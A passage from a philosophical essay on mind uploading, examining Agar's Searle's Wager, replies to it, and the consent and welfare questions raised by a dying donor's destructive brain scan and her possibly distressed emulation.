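Agar therefore needs to show that enormous gains are worth less to us than their size suggests. He points out that most people would prefer a one in ten chance of $1 million to a one in a thousand chance of $100 million, though the expected winnings are equal. Modest enhancements would satisfy most of our desires, such as the desire to live longer without disease. Extreme ones might take away what we care about. Parents, for example, would find it chilling to learn that they would one day stop caring about their children.

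Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, replies to Agar that we cannot live by a rule against acts that might entail death, because too many ordinary acts would break it. He also thinks Agar overestimates the probability of death. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded that a bare possibility of death is not enough, and appealed to epistemic modesty. If other people have equally good access to the facts and no outside motive for their opinion, we should take seriously that they may be right. He imagines an omniscient being who offers a small prize if our philosophical commitments are true and death if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he would not take the bet. The blog notes that this restates the wager more than it supports it.

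Agar guessed that philosophers of mind would be hostile to Searle. The PhilPapers survey of philosophers in general gives mixed evidence. In Searle's best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Sixty-seven per cent of respondents said there was no understanding in this case, and 18 per cent said there was. When the survey asked which groups have some conscious members, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, and 27 per cent rejected or leaned against it. Many philosophers evidently agree with Searle about the example without concluding that software could never be conscious.

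The wager still works if the emulation is conscious, because Mara also dies if it is somebody else. Gradual replacement, which Chalmers considers the safest route, may not avoid the wager either. Agar suggests that if Searle is right, replacing a brain bit by bit would resemble Alzheimer's disease, but the patient would still perform every task and so would never notice her mind shrinking.

Agar makes an exception for the terminally ill, who have little to lose. For a woman with one month to live and a credence of 0.3 that she would survive as an emulation, uploading breaks even if her life as an emulation is worth a little over three months. He thinks few people will be in this position, because medicine will probably learn to extend biological life indefinitely before anyone can upload. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this forecast does not help a dying patient if uploading is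 available and the medicine is not. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* instead warns of the risk of refusing, imagining grandchildren a century from now who ask why our generation rejected brain preservation and uploading when they could have saved us.

For a healthy donor, a low credence in survival gives two reasons against the scan, since she would probably die and a new person would probably bear the risk of distress. For a dying donor, the two considerations conflict. At a credence of 0.3, the scan is a good bet for her because she has only a month of life to lose, but there is a 70 per cent chance that somebody else will bear any distress. Agar's exception shows that the gamble can be rational for her, but not that it is permissible.

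### Whether the donor's own belief should decide

If Mara's credence is 0.9 and the team's is 0.3, the formula gives a weight of 0.19 using her figure and 0.73 using theirs. She might say that she should choose the figure, because it concerns her own survival and nobody has shown her to be wrong.

*Diachronic Self-making* defends a view that would give Mara's belief a larger role. On this view, each of us is, roughly, whatever best fits our beliefs about "I", as long as the fit is not accidental. If Mara sincerely thinks of the emulation's future as her own, that might help make it hers. The main difficulty is that people's beliefs about themselves change, which seems to produce contradictory verdicts. The paper responds by allowing people to overlap, much as Lewis does. The emulation might then share its past with a second person who died in the scan, and we would again have to ask what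 their joint signature on the consent form covered.

The theory also makes it worryingly easy to consent on the emulation's behalf. If two donors had equally good scans and equally distressed emulations, but only one donor believed in uploading, the theory would imply that only that donor's emulation had agreed to the risk. Beliefs may determine identity, but a team should hesitate to excuse itself on that basis when somebody else may be suffering.

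Under ordinary morality, people may act on contested beliefs when they alone bear the consequences. An adult Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life, but courts often authorise one for her child. The team does not know whether Mara is like the adult refusing for herself or the parent refusing for her child. Mara would say she is risking only herself, but her confidence cannot settle the question. A hunter who sincerely believes he is shooting at a deer still needs good grounds for that belief before he fires into a bush.

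Donors are also likely to overestimate their chance of surviving a destructive scan. Most volunteers will be people who expect to survive, and a dying woman has a strong motive to believe that she will. By Agar's own test of modesty, others have less reason to defer to an opinion with such a motive behind it. The company's opinion is no better if the company earns a fee for each scan. A committee with nothing to gain from either answer should set the figure and publish its reasons so that donors can challenge them.

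The committee can set conditions on Mara's scan without deciding whether she would survive it. It need only accept that she might not, and that somebody else might therefore be hurt. If it had to declare that she would not survive, a liberal would have a strong objection that it was imposing its metaphysics on a dying woman. Instead, it could approve the scan on conditions that protect the emulation whoever it is, such as constant monitoring and an immediate pause if it shows distress. If Mara is right about her survival, she benefits from these conditions herself.

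The donor's belief should decide whether she is scanned. If she thinks uploading is death, a committee's 0.9 credence that she is mistaken does not justify scanning her. Chalmers notes that people who have their brains preserved can leave instructions for what to do with the brains, and that their views on uploading may reasonably affect those instructions. A team should follow an instruction not to run an emulation, even decades later.

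A donor's belief that the emulation will be someone else can also undermine her consent. Suppose Mara agrees to the scan because she thinks the emulation will be a stranger, whose suffering does not much trouble her. If she is wrong and the emulation is Mara, the person who suffers did sign the form, but she never accepted the suffering as a risk to herself. The team therefore cannot treat her signature as acceptance of that risk.
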